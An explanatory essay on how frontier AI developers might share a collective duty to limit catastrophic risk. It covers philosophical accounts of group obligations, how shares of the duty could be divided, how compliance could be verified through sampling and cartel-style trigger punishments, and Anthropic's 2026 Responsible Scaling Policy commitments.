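# Shared obligations among AI developers and how collective compliance can be verified

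## What a group can owe, and what that requires of each member

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, but they share a problem in that no single developer controls the risk to the public. A serious accident with any one company's model could harm people who have no connection to that company, so the risk depends on all the developers.

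People often say that AI developers must together keep the total risk from frontier AI low. This is a collective obligation, a requirement that falls on a group and that no member can meet alone. A member's share is what the collective obligation requires of that member. Philosophers disagree about whether a loose group can owe anything, and about how to work out the shares if it can. Most of their examples involve lakes, offices and burning cars, but much of the argument also applies to companies.

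### Six developers and a 3% limit

Take an invented case. Six developers must together keep the yearly chance of a serious accident under 3%. Suppose that their risks are independent, so that an accident at one company makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. A year passes safely only if all six avoid an accident, so the six chances of avoiding one multiply:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)(1 − p₆)

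If each of the six developers runs a risk of 0.5%, the total is 1 − 0.995⁶, or 2.96%, which is just within the limit. If one developer runs a risk of 5% instead, the total rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.995⁵, or 7.35%. The other five cannot bring the group back within the limit, because the total would still be 5% even if they all cut their own risk to zero.

The result hardly depends on whether the risks are independent. The chance of at least one accident is always at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of all six. With one developer at 5% and five at 0.5%, it is between 5% and 7.5%. The group succeeds only if all six developers avoid an accident.

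The numbers only illustrate the structure. Nobody can measure a developer's risk to half a percentage point, which is one reason a single decision rarely reveals a breach.

### Why each developer has a reason to do less

All six might prefer the safe outcome and still fail to reach it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield gave an early statement of this worry for AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI. They describe a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that it is in its own interest not to. An older definition, by the political theorist Jon Elster, required that not cooperating be in each party's interest whatever the others do. The three deliberately weakened this to require only that it be in each party's interest given what that party expects the others to do, which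 is more hopeful because expectations can change.

When coming first is worth more than coming second, an AI company can improve its expected place in the race by trimming careful testing, which takes time and money. This worsens its rivals' expected places, so they trim their testing too. The companies end up about where they would have been anyway, but every system is riskier. Askell and her colleagues call this a race to the bottom on safety. Their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first, and they grant that there may not be one, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. To study a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this. Their best guess is that drug companies avoid a similar race because regulation, liability and market pressure have already raised minimum safety standards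 in that industry.

"Cooperating" in this sense is a fairly modest thing. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and it can go on competing over everything else. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it more likely:

- developers trust each other;
- they gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not;
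- a company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation;
- everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

In the six-developer case, the third condition looks like the hardest to meet. Suppose one rival's risk is 5%, four others are at 0.5% each, and the sixth developer is deciding whether to cut its own risk from 1% to 0.5%. The cut might delay it by months, and would lower the total risk from 7.8% to 7.35%, still far over the limit.

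### Whether six rivals can owe anything together

None of this settles whether anyone has failed in a duty when the total goes over 3%. *The Tripartite Model* (Collins 2019), the opening chapter of a book on group duties, sorts groups into collectives, coalitions and combinations, and Collins argues that only collectives can have duties of their own. A collective has a procedure for making decisions as a group, operates it more or less rationally, and can take moral considerations into account. A coalition lacks such a procedure, but its members openly hold the same goal and are disposed to work together towards it. Any other set of agents is a combination. Part of the reason for limiting duties to collectives is that agents take their duties into account when deciding what to do, and a group that cannot make decisions cannot do this.

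A group can easily become a collective on this account. Three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on lunch are probably one already. The members must be committed to abiding by the group's decision, that decision must come from their input without simply being a list of their separate decisions, and they must carry it out on the group's behalf. Collins thinks even price-fixing corporations might qualify. So six AI developers could acquire a group duty by setting up a body that decides on safety limits, provided they meant to stick to its decisions.

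Without such a body, they are probably a combination. Each developer wants to win, but that is not a shared goal. Collins illustrates this with two tennis players who each want to win the same match, and with bankers who each want their own bank to survive. The developers also want to avoid a catastrophe, which is a goal they can all hold at once, but members of a coalition must also be disposed to act on one another to bring the goal about, and it is uncertain whether rivals are. On Collins's account, the six owe nothing as a group whether they are a coalition or a combination. Each company can instead have a coordination duty, which is its own duty to respond to the others with a view to keeping the risk down. In later work, *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins (2023) argues that groups which are not agents cannot bear obligations, "at least" if they are large ones like humanity or carbon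 emitters. Six companies are not a large group, so that argument leaves their case undecided.

The main objection to this approach is that it leaves out duties that no one can fulfil alone. In *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, Anne Schwenkenbecher describes ten passers-by who see a motorcyclist pinned under a burning car that they can lift only together. If people only have duties they are able to carry out, no single passer-by has a duty to free the motorcyclist. One can still say that each ought to help start a joint effort, but then nobody has the duty to free the motorcyclist, a drawback that the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith accepts. Schwenkenbecher instead thinks the passers-by hold the duty jointly, somewhat as two people play a duet: "playing a duet" is true of the pair but of neither player alone, and it doesn't require a third being besides the two players.

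Each person is then supposed to use what Schwenkenbecher calls we-reasoning, which starts from the best thing the group could do and works back to that person's part in it. In ordinary reasoning, a passer-by instead asks what is best given what the others will probably do. Schwenkenbecher also separates cases in which success needs every available contributor from cases in which there are some to spare. Herd immunity has some to spare, since vaccinating around 90% of people may be enough. The six developers need every contributor whenever each of them, left to itself, would run at 5%.

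Applying Schwenkenbecher's theory to companies is a stretch, because *Getting Our Act Together* expressly sets organisations and corporate agents aside. AI developers might also fail a condition in *Knowing When We Have Collective Moral Obligations* (Schwenkenbecher, 2021), which requires that conscientious moral deliberation lead all the members, or enough of them, to believe that some joint course of action is best. Suppose that several developers each sincerely conclude that their own company is the most careful and that the world is safest if it stays in front. Their joint obligation then seems to lapse because of an honest disagreement about strategy, which seems to excuse them too easily.

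In *Collective Obligations*, Bill Wringe places the obligation on the group itself. In his main example, two people share an office whose roof is starting to collapse, and somebody has to send a warning by email. A understands roofs but cannot use email, while B can use email but knows nothing about roofs. Wringe thinks the pair has an obligation to send the warning, and that this explains why A ought to dictate and B ought to type. If their skills were swapped, their individual duties would swap too, but the pair's obligation would stay the same. Wringe takes this to indicate that the pair's obligation is more basic. For the six developers, this would mean that the 3% limit binds the group regardless of which company has which abilities, and that each company's own duty follows from its abilities.

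Felix Pinkert, who also defends joint obligations for loose groups, holds that these obligations depend on what the members can jointly do at a given time. Whether six rivals have such an obligation this year is then largely a factual question. They might be unable to meet the limit in January because they have no way to test for the relevant danger, but able to meet it by June.

Gunnar Björnsson's *Essentially Shared Obligations* (2014) gives the account that seems to fit the developers best. Alice, Bertha and Claudia live around a lake and have just learned that their boat-painting solvent is killing the fish. The fish will survive if at least two of the three stop using it. If any two are going to carry on regardless, the third cannot save the fish and so has no obligation to save them. Yet it still seems that the three of them ought to save the fish. Björnsson explains this with a test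 that applies to both individuals and groups. A party has an obligation to do something if, were it to care as much as one can reasonably demand, this would ensure in the normal way that the thing gets done. If all three neighbours cared that much, the fish would live, so the three have an obligation to save them and share the blame if they die.

If the total would stay under 3% with each of the six developers caring as much as anyone could fairly ask, they are under the obligation now. They do not need a joint committee, and it does not matter that they dislike each other.

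Björnsson also considers variations in which each neighbour knows that the others refuse to stop, or in which stopping alone would even kill the fish a little faster. He accepts that no single neighbour may then have any reason to stop. This resembles a familiar argument from AI companies, that a careful developer who drops out only leaves the field to careless ones. On his account, the argument can excuse each company taken separately without excusing the group. But each member of a group still has at least a defeasible obligation to make its willingness to act known, by an explicit offer or some modest first step, when the members would be more likely to reach an important end if they knew of each other's willingness. Some developers have promised, in one form or another, to slow down if competitors do the same, which looks like an attempt to meet this obligation.

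The dispute makes little practical difference to the first step. Collins would have each developer act responsively towards the others, and Björnsson would have each declare its readiness, but for six companies that all know each other these come to much the same thing. The difference matters after a failure. Suppose the total reaches 7.35% and every company can point to some sincere effort at coordination. Collins may find no remaining breach, while Björnsson would still blame the group if more concern from all its members would have prevented the failure. Collins's view is more appealing when the group is billions of emitters. But six companies could set up a decision procedure in a few meetings, so on either view each is at fault for a long failure to do so.

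### Dividing the obligation into shares

Even if everyone agreed that the six companies owe it to the public to stay under 3%, no company would yet know what it had to do. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, argues that this is true of nearly all collective duties. Ten guests may together have a claim to a whole birthday cake, but it follows that each gets a tenth only if we add the premise that the cake should be split equally. Schulz calls this added premise a distributive scheme. Similarly, a student society that has to organise a protest needs people to get the permits, run the publicity and paint the banner, but its duty doesn't determine who does which job. He complains that philosophers of collective duty have mostly neglected how to divide such duties among members, and suggests borrowing from the long debate about distributive justice.

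The most common schemes divide the obligation equally, by capacity, by contribution to the problem, or by role. The shares they assign can differ widely when developers start with different levels of risk. In a modified version of the example, one developer runs a 4% risk before anyone takes precautions and the other five run 1% each, for a combined risk of 8.7%.

| Scheme | Developer starting at 4% | Five developers starting at 1% | Total |
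|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts of one percentage point | 3% | 0% | 3.00% |
| Equal ceilings | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.96% |
| By contribution: cuts in proportion to starting risk | 1.33% | 0.33% | 2.97% |
| By capacity: two of the five cannot afford any cut | 0.25% | 0.25% for three, 1% for two | 2.97% |

"Equally" is ambiguous. If every company cuts its risk by the same number of percentage points, the five fairly careful companies have to eliminate their risk altogether while the riskiest continues at 3%, and the group only just meets the limit. If every company has the same ceiling on its risk, the riskiest has to remove seven eighths of its risk and the others half of theirs.

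Whether sharing by contribution is fairer depends on how it is applied. In the table, each company's share of the reduction matches its share of the original risk, so the company that started out careless keeps an allowance four times as large as anyone else's. Requiring those who create an excess to remove it would bring the ceilings closer to equal.

In a rescue, it is natural to divide duties by capacity. Björnsson observes that people look to rich countries to stop climate change partly because those countries are better able to do it. Collins suggests that a member's share of a group's duty might depend on its power within the group, whereas its share of the blame depends more on what it contributed to the wrong. But unlike the passers-by, who did not set fire to the car, AI developers create the risk they have to control. If a company cannot afford to bring its own model's risk below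 1%, it seems more plausible that it should not be training the model than that the other companies should do more. So capacity is probably better for deciding who should pay for shared work, such as developing tests that everyone can use.

Roles cannot go in the table, because they presuppose some organisation. In Schulz's example, a trained lifeboat crew can launch at once because its members know their positions, while bystanders with the same boat first have to work out who steers. Developers could create roles by agreement, for instance by having one company run a shared register of incidents. As Schulz points out, though, this only moves the question of fairness earlier, to when somebody assigns the roles.

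### When one developer does less than its share

Suppose the six have settled on 0.5% each, and then one of them runs at 2%. The total rises to 4.43%. The other five could bring it back under 3% by each cutting their rate a further 60%, to 0.2%. Philosophers call this "taking up the slack", which means doing more than one's share because another member does less. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, survey the wider field of what morality requires of people when others do not meet their own moral obligations.

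According to *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, Liam Murphy holds that each of us must do what would be our fair share if everyone complied, and no more, even when others do not comply. He thinks it would be unfair to make us suffer for other people's moral failings. On this view, the five compliant developers could stay at 0.5% without doing anything wrong. The post's objection is that the people in need of help are also suffering for other people's moral failings, and far more seriously.

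David Miller reaches a similar conclusion to Murphy's by a different argument. *Taking up the slack?* (Miller 2013) considers a situation very close to the developers': many agents can avert a harm by acting together, there is a fair way to divide the responsibility, and then some of them fail to do their part. Miller argues that responsibility for the missing part stays with those who failed, so nobody can require those who complied to take it on.

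Anja Karnein agrees that the extra burden is unfair and that the responsibility does not shift, but she still thinks there can be a duty to take up the slack. What an agent owes to third parties is separate from how it stands towards its fellow duty bearers. The five developers have a grievance against the sixth. According to *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, those who hold back treat the others unfairly when they do so out of a blameworthy indifference to moral reasons and their failure leaves the others with more to do. But the five have no such grievance against the public, which bears the risk.

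For AI, Karnein's position seems stronger, because the people at risk took no part in dividing up the shares. But it means that a developer can run at 2% and leave its rivals to make up the difference, and the more conscientious they are, the more it can rely on them to do so. The five would therefore have reason both to make up the difference and to put pressure on the sixth.

Once a single developer reaches 3%, the others have no slack to take up, however the dispute over what they owe is settled. They can only try to change that developer's behaviour. Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *What Collective Obligations Mean for Individual Agents*, even says that people under a collective obligation may sometimes use force to make the others comply. Rival companies plainly may not use force on each other, and the nearest lawful equivalent is probably to ask a government to enforce compliance.

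### Making a vague duty precise by agreement

Much of what people want from AI developers is an imperfect duty, which leaves its holder to choose when and how to act, so a single omission is not a breach. Giving to charity is the usual example. For AI developers, such duties include investing in safety research and sharing what they learn about dangerous capabilities. A company that publishes no safety research for three months has not clearly done anything wrong, and the same is true of the next three months.

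Allen Buchanan argues in *Perfecting Imperfect Duties* that firms can themselves turn an imperfect duty into a definite one by agreeing on who does what. If six developers agree that each will spend a stated share of its computing power on safety research, or test every new model for a stated list of dangers before release, any of them that fails to do so breaks a duty that did not exist in that form before the agreement.

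Buchanan, who writes about business in general, expects several benefits when firms coordinate and each has a definite duty. A firm with a definite duty has less room for moral laxity, because it can no longer tell itself that it will do its part later. Coordination eliminates duplicated work and fills gaps; without it, six developers might all test for the same danger and miss another. Some problems can be solved only with enough resources, which a joint effort can provide. Coordination also gives some assurance to firms that would comply if they thought their competitors were doing their fair share. He also thinks firms contribute more overall when they see the burden as fairly divided.

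Assurance also matters on Askell and colleagues' definition, because a company holds back based on what it expects the others to do. An agreement can change that expectation, but only if the companies can tell whether the others are keeping to it. Such an agreement also raises a legal worry. Askell and colleagues note that antitrust law exists to stop companies from colluding at the expense of consumers, and an agreement between competitors about how carefully (and so how fast) to build their products may look similar to outsiders.

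If the developers in such an agreement set their shares, and also agreed on how to revise its terms and undertook to accept the result, they would have roughly the group decision procedure that Collins requires. On her view too, there would then be a group that could owe something. But the group would include only the developers who signed. If five developers sign and keep every term, and the sixth stays out and runs at 5%, the total is still over 3%.

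## Why a single decision rarely shows a breach

Suppose all six developers had signed, and one of them then released a powerful new model on schedule, without taking extra weeks for safety work. Outsiders could learn very little from the release about whether the company had kept its word. They would need verification, which means checking compliance using evidence that does not depend only on the word of the party being checked. A single decision rarely provides enough of that evidence, for at least five reasons.

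### What stands between a decision and a verdict

Most imperfect duties leave a developer enough latitude that a single decision does not show a breach. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident lay behind the decision. In its safety framework, which is its published policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where its more definite commitments do not apply. A company can strongly consider a pause and then carry on, so starting training in November would not by itself have shown a breach of this commitment.

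A developer may also have done nothing because another had already done what was needed. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies had told the US government. When two companies find the same flaw, one report is enough to warn the government. If one company keeps quiet because it knows the other has reported the flaw, the public is probably no worse off, but the same silence would be serious if neither had reported it. An observer has to know what the whole group did to tell these situations apart.

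Other promises are conditional. They apply only if, for example, competitors do the same, and outsiders often cannot check the condition. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If the company releases such a model without delay, it may have broken the promise, or it may have lacked clear evidence that it was ahead. Rivals keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition holds. Before each release, it could at least publish its judgement on whether the condition holds, so that outsiders could dispute it.

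In other cases the relevant act happens inside the company. Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The public can see when a model is released, but not when engineers first use it to develop its successor. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most advanced models, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Most people had to take the company's word for it. In their joint statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI say that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but readers cannot check this because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery, possibly for good security reasons.

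AI developers sometimes invite outsiders to examine internal information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News reported that Anthropic had invited METR to review internal data and interview staff. An auditor with such access still has to decide what to examine.

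Finally, people can sometimes see only the group's total result. A group that just meets the 3% limit has a 97% chance of getting through a year without a serious accident. If one member's risk is 5% and the group's total is 7.35%, the chance is still almost 93%. Even ten safe years in a row would be weak evidence, because the compliant group would have a 74% chance of achieving them and the other group a 47% chance. When an accident happens, it may be hard to trace. If criminals used several companies' models to prepare an attack, investigators could not tell from the damage alone whose safeguards failed.

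### What a run of decisions can reveal

When an obligation leaves latitude in how to meet it, a single choice is easier to defend than a long series of similar ones. Someone who gives nothing to charity this month may still be generous, but someone who has given nothing in twenty years probably isn't.

AI developers sometimes delay releases on safety grounds. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems, quoted by Beaumont. Suppose that a compliant developer delays 30% of its releases for such reasons. It still releases 70% on time, so one on-time release is almost no evidence of a breach. If each decision is independent, the chance that the developer delays none of n releases is 0.7ⁿ, which is 16.8% for five releases and 2.8% for ten.

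The chance that a developer with no delays is compliant depends on how common non-compliance is, as well as on these figures. Suppose an observer knows that exactly one of the six developers never delays a release, but has no idea which. After one developer has made n releases without a delay, the chance that it is the non-compliant one is 1/(1 + 5 × 0.7ⁿ).

| Releases without a delay | Chance of this record for a compliant developer | Chance that this developer is the one that never delays |
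|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 17% |
| 1 | 70% | 22% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 54% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 88% |

A single release moves the suspicion only from 17% to 22%. After ten, the observer has good reason to ask questions.

Watching six companies raises the chance of a false alarm, a check that points to a breach where there is none. If all six are compliant, the chance that at least one of them shows no delay in ten releases is 1 − (1 − 0.028)⁶, or about 16%. The observer could lower this chance to 4% by waiting for 14 releases without a delay, but that would make cheating easier for a developer that delays occasionally. A developer that delays 10% of its releases, a third as often as it should, has a 77% chance of at least one delay in 14 and so of passing the test.

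This assumes that each release passes or fails independently of the others, which is doubtful for AI models. Successive releases often share training methods and safeguards, so if one is safe enough to release on time, the next probably is too. In an extreme case, ten releases come in five pairs, and both models in a pair always pass or fail together. A compliant developer then has a 16.8% chance of delaying none of the ten, about six times the earlier figure.

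An even larger problem is that nobody knows whether 30% is the right rate. If a careful developer would delay only 10% of its releases, it has a 35% chance of no delay in ten releases, and there is a 92% chance that at least one of six such developers will have none. An observer could estimate the proper rate from the industry's average, but if the whole industry is lax, the average will be too low. The best developer might also have the fewest delays because it finds problems early. And once outsiders start counting delays, a company can announce a few short ones that do it little harm. So a run of releases without a delay is probably a better reason to investigate a company than to punish it.

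A pattern also takes time to appear. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each decide, at a public review date, whether to pause or advance an AI programme. Both would rather pause together than advance together, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Monitoring can change this if a finding comes in time for the other side to respond. If late findings hurt the deviator less, deterrence needs more monitoring. A developer might take a year or more to make ten releases, and by then it may already have gained what it wanted from cutting corners.

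### Checking a random sample

An inspector who is allowed inside does not have to wait for a suspicious pattern. Suppose a company made N decisions last year that fell under an agreement, and D of them were breaches. The inspector picks n decisions at random and never picks the same one twice, which statisticians call sampling without replacement. The detection probability, meaning the chance that the check finds a breach that exists, is

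P(at least one breach found) = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that happen to miss every breach. With 10 breaches among 200 decisions, a check of 20 finds at least one with a probability of 66%. To get above 90%, the inspector has to check 41.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections this way. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies that contain an average of 5.2 kg of uranium-235 each. The agency aims to detect the loss of 75 kg, and a cheat would have to replace at least 15 assemblies with dummies to take that much. Inspectors who measure only five assemblies have a better than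 even chance of finding a dummy, which meets the agency's standard for this material. The agency wants a 90% chance for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are closer to use in a weapon.

This works because the inspectors have a complete record and count all the fuel assemblies, which are distinct objects. It's much less obvious what would count as one of an AI company's 200 decisions. A decision to release a model leaves a trace, but a decision not to run a certain test may leave none. If the ten breaches are missing from the record, a sample of any size will miss them. The same difficulty affects hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes locating the computers used for AI from verifying that known computers are not being used for a large training run. Inspecting the known computers can't reveal what is happening on the others.

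The calculation also requires agreement on what counts as a breach. Geist distinguishes between items missing all or most of the declared material, some of it, or only a small fraction, and each kind of defect needs a different measurement. Two competent reviewers of an AI company may disagree about whether it tested a model carefully enough. If reviewers recognise only half of the breaches they examine, the chance of finding one in the sample of 20 drops from 66% to about 40%.

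A reviewer who checks only a sample of decisions will probably miss a breach that happens once, even if the reviewer makes no mistakes and the record is complete. If one of 200 decisions is a breach, a random sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including it. Sampling is a good way to catch repeated breaches, such as skipping a required test whenever a deadline is close. For the few decisions that could each cause a disaster, such as releasing a company's most capable model, it seems better to check every one.

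### Punishment when members see only the total

The firms in a cartel agree to restrict their output to keep prices high, but they cannot see each other's conduct, and each can gain by secretly selling more than its share. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1964 that cheating is hard to detect in an uncertain market. As Clarke (1983) puts Stigler's point, apparent cheating could be the result of outlying data.

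Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel might police itself anyway. Their model runs as follows:

1. Each firm chooses its output in secret. Everyone sees the market price, which depends on the firms' total output and on demand. Demand fluctuates at random, and no firm observes it directly.
2. The firms agree on a restricted output for each of them and on a trigger price.
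3. As long as the price stays at or above the trigger, they all keep to the restricted outputs.
4. If the price falls below the trigger, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, whatever caused the fall. Then they go back to the restricted outputs.

In ordinary competition, each firm produces whatever is most profitable for it given what the others produce. Let g be a firm's expected profit in a period of cooperation and c its profit in a period of competition. Let F be the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a cooperative period, and β, a number between 0 and 1, the weight that the firm gives to the next period's profit compared with this one's. If competition lasts T − 1 periods each time, the arrangement is worth this much to the firm:

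V = c/(1 − β) + (g − c)/(1 − β + (β − βᵀ)F)

The first term is what the firm would earn by competing forever, and the second is the extra value of cooperation, which shrinks as F grows. A firm that secretly produces a little more raises its own g, but the extra output lowers the price, which raises F. The cartel must choose terms under which no firm can make a net gain by changing its output. At the agreed output, the added risk of setting off a punishment exactly offsets the gain from producing slightly more.

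Under such terms no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this because it can work out that the others have no reason to. When the price falls below the trigger, they all understand that demand was weak, yet they still punish each other. If they let the low price pass, producing more would no longer carry any risk, and no firm would find it worthwhile to cooperate. A firm also cannot gain by sitting out the punishment alone, because competing is its best response while the others compete.

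Green and Porter describe a hypothetical industry with weekly prices, where each week there is a 2.5% chance that the price triggers a punishment lasting ten weeks. Cooperation lasts 40 weeks on average, so the firms spend about a fifth of their time punishing each other even though none of them has cheated. The numbers are close to Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s.

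*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which deals partly with AI governance, analyses trigger arrangements in which false alarms never occur. If such an arrangement holds, nobody ever has to carry out the threatened punishment. Green and Porter thought that this result came from assuming certainty, and AI developers have little certainty about each other.

The model implies that when a group sees only a total, a punishment does not prove that anyone cheated. The group still has to carry out the punishment when its members believe they are innocent, because otherwise the threat would deter nobody. The punishment falls on careful and careless members alike. A group may do better with a less demanding standard. In related work on similar firms, Porter found that the best cartel gives up some profit in normal times so that it needs fewer and shorter punishments.

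By a rough calculation, a group of AI developers would have fewer false alarms if each published its own incident count instead of only the group's total. Suppose that six developers have minor incidents independently, averaging one per quarter for a careful developer and three for a careless one. If they publish only the total and treat 11 or more incidents as an alarm, the chance of a false alarm is 4.3% each quarter when all are careful. When one is careless, the chance of an alarm is 18%. If each instead publishes its own count, and five or more incidents at any developer triggers an alarm, a careless developer triggers one equally often. The chance of a false alarm falls to 2.2%, and the group can see which developer triggered it. Economists have studied both situations in cartels. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) contrast Green and Porter's setting, in which the price is public and quantities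 are private, with one in which each firm's quantity is public but its prices are private.

The comparison with cartels has limits. Green and Porter assume a stable industry in which firms know each other's costs, and they admit that few industries fit. A developer might well hide an incident, whereas a firm cannot hide the market price. The largest difference is who suffers from the punishment. When a cartel breaks down for ten weeks, its customers pay lower prices. If AI developers punished each other by resuming a race, the public would bear more of the risk that the agreement was meant to reduce. Developers would need some other penalty, such as a payment that depends on the group's result.

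### Five questions about any arrangement

The penalty that a group can use depends on what its members can observe, and what they can observe depends partly on who does the checking. Five questions bring out these connections, and Green and Porter's cartel gives simple answers to all of them:

- **Who owes the obligation?** Every firm in the cartel does. A firm outside it owes nothing.
- **How does each member get its share?** The firms agree on an output for each before they start.
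- **What can others observe?** They see the market price and nothing else about their rivals' conduct.
- **Who checks?** Every firm does, by watching the price, so the cartel needs no inspector.
- **What follows a breach?** All the firms compete for a fixed time if the price falls below the trigger. A small breach may escape notice, and weak demand can bring on the same punishment with no breach at all.

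## Anthropic's policy: what one company will do and what all should do

AI developers mostly set their own obligations, in safety frameworks that each company drafts, applies and revises by itself, whereas the firms in Green and Porter's cartel agree on their shares together. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

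This policy is voluntary and places obligations only on Anthropic. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also used it to set out what every frontier developer should do, so it shows how one company distinguishes its own share from the group's obligation.

### Two columns

Before version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, the policy consisted mainly of if-then rules. Anthropic promised to pause development if a model reached a stated level of dangerous capability and the company lacked the matching safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces that promise with a table of dangerous capabilities. For each capability, one column gives the safeguards that Anthropic plans to have whatever its competitors do. The other gives what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and the company says it cannot commit to following these recommendations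 on its own.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is the collective action problem. If a careful developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic granted that this had not happened yet. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also said it had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and the results didn't settle whether the models were dangerous. Slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were released before they finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone.

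One row covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Its two columns compare roughly as follows.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What every frontier developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse of the model | Complete ambitious research projects on security; get better at finding holes in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them | Make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by leading states, becomes much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
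| Malicious insiders | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble | Make a strong argument that even insiders with full access, up to the chief executive, get no significant help in causing a catastrophe |
| The model's own behaviour | Test it systematically, partly by studying the model's inner workings | Make a strong argument that the model has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

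Anthropic's plan lists activities, which are much easier to observe than the results listed in the recommendation. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had launched the planned security projects, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October the company finished its work on finding holes in its safeguards almost three months early, at least for the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But the company could complete every item in its plan and still be unable to argue that a hostile state could not steal its model.

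Anthropic promised more in earlier versions of its policy. Williams and Freund point out that it would have had to make a positive case for safety once a model could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. The closest current equivalent is the "strong argument" in the recommendations.

In Schwenkenbecher's terms, the recommendations come from we-reasoning, because they start from what would make the whole industry safe and work back to each developer's part. Anthropic based its own plan on what was ambitious but achievable for one company. The recommended level of security depends on the strongest likely thief outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to guard against theft by each other, so each one's burden would get somewhat lighter as more joined.

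### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy includes three conditional commitments that fall between the company's own plan and its advice to all AI developers. They are in Appendix A, and their wording has not changed since version 3.0. In this appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | Must it delay? |
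|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it does so |
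| General upleveling | Strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's lack of information about its rivals weakens the three commitments to different degrees.

The first is lopsided because Anthropic needs clear evidence before the commitment applies, but the commitment ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. Fairly weak evidence about a rival's unreleased model could be enough to end it.

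The second commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant competitor at once, so a single developer that is careful but secretive would release Anthropic from it. Suppose there are five relevant competitors, all of them careful, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one, independently of the others. The chance that it gets strong evidence about all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the chance for each is 50%, the chance for all five falls to 3%. With only two relevant competitors, the figures are 64% and 25%.

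General upleveling is the easiest of the three to check because it requires evidence about only one competitor, and companies sometimes publish their safeguards. It is also the only one that never requires a delay, and Anthropic judges for itself whether the cost is comparable.

None of the three covers the situation where a close competitor has weak safeguards. This situation is roughly the example of six developers where one runs at 5%, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for rewriting its policy. In this situation Anthropic may pause if it thinks best, but it has not promised to.

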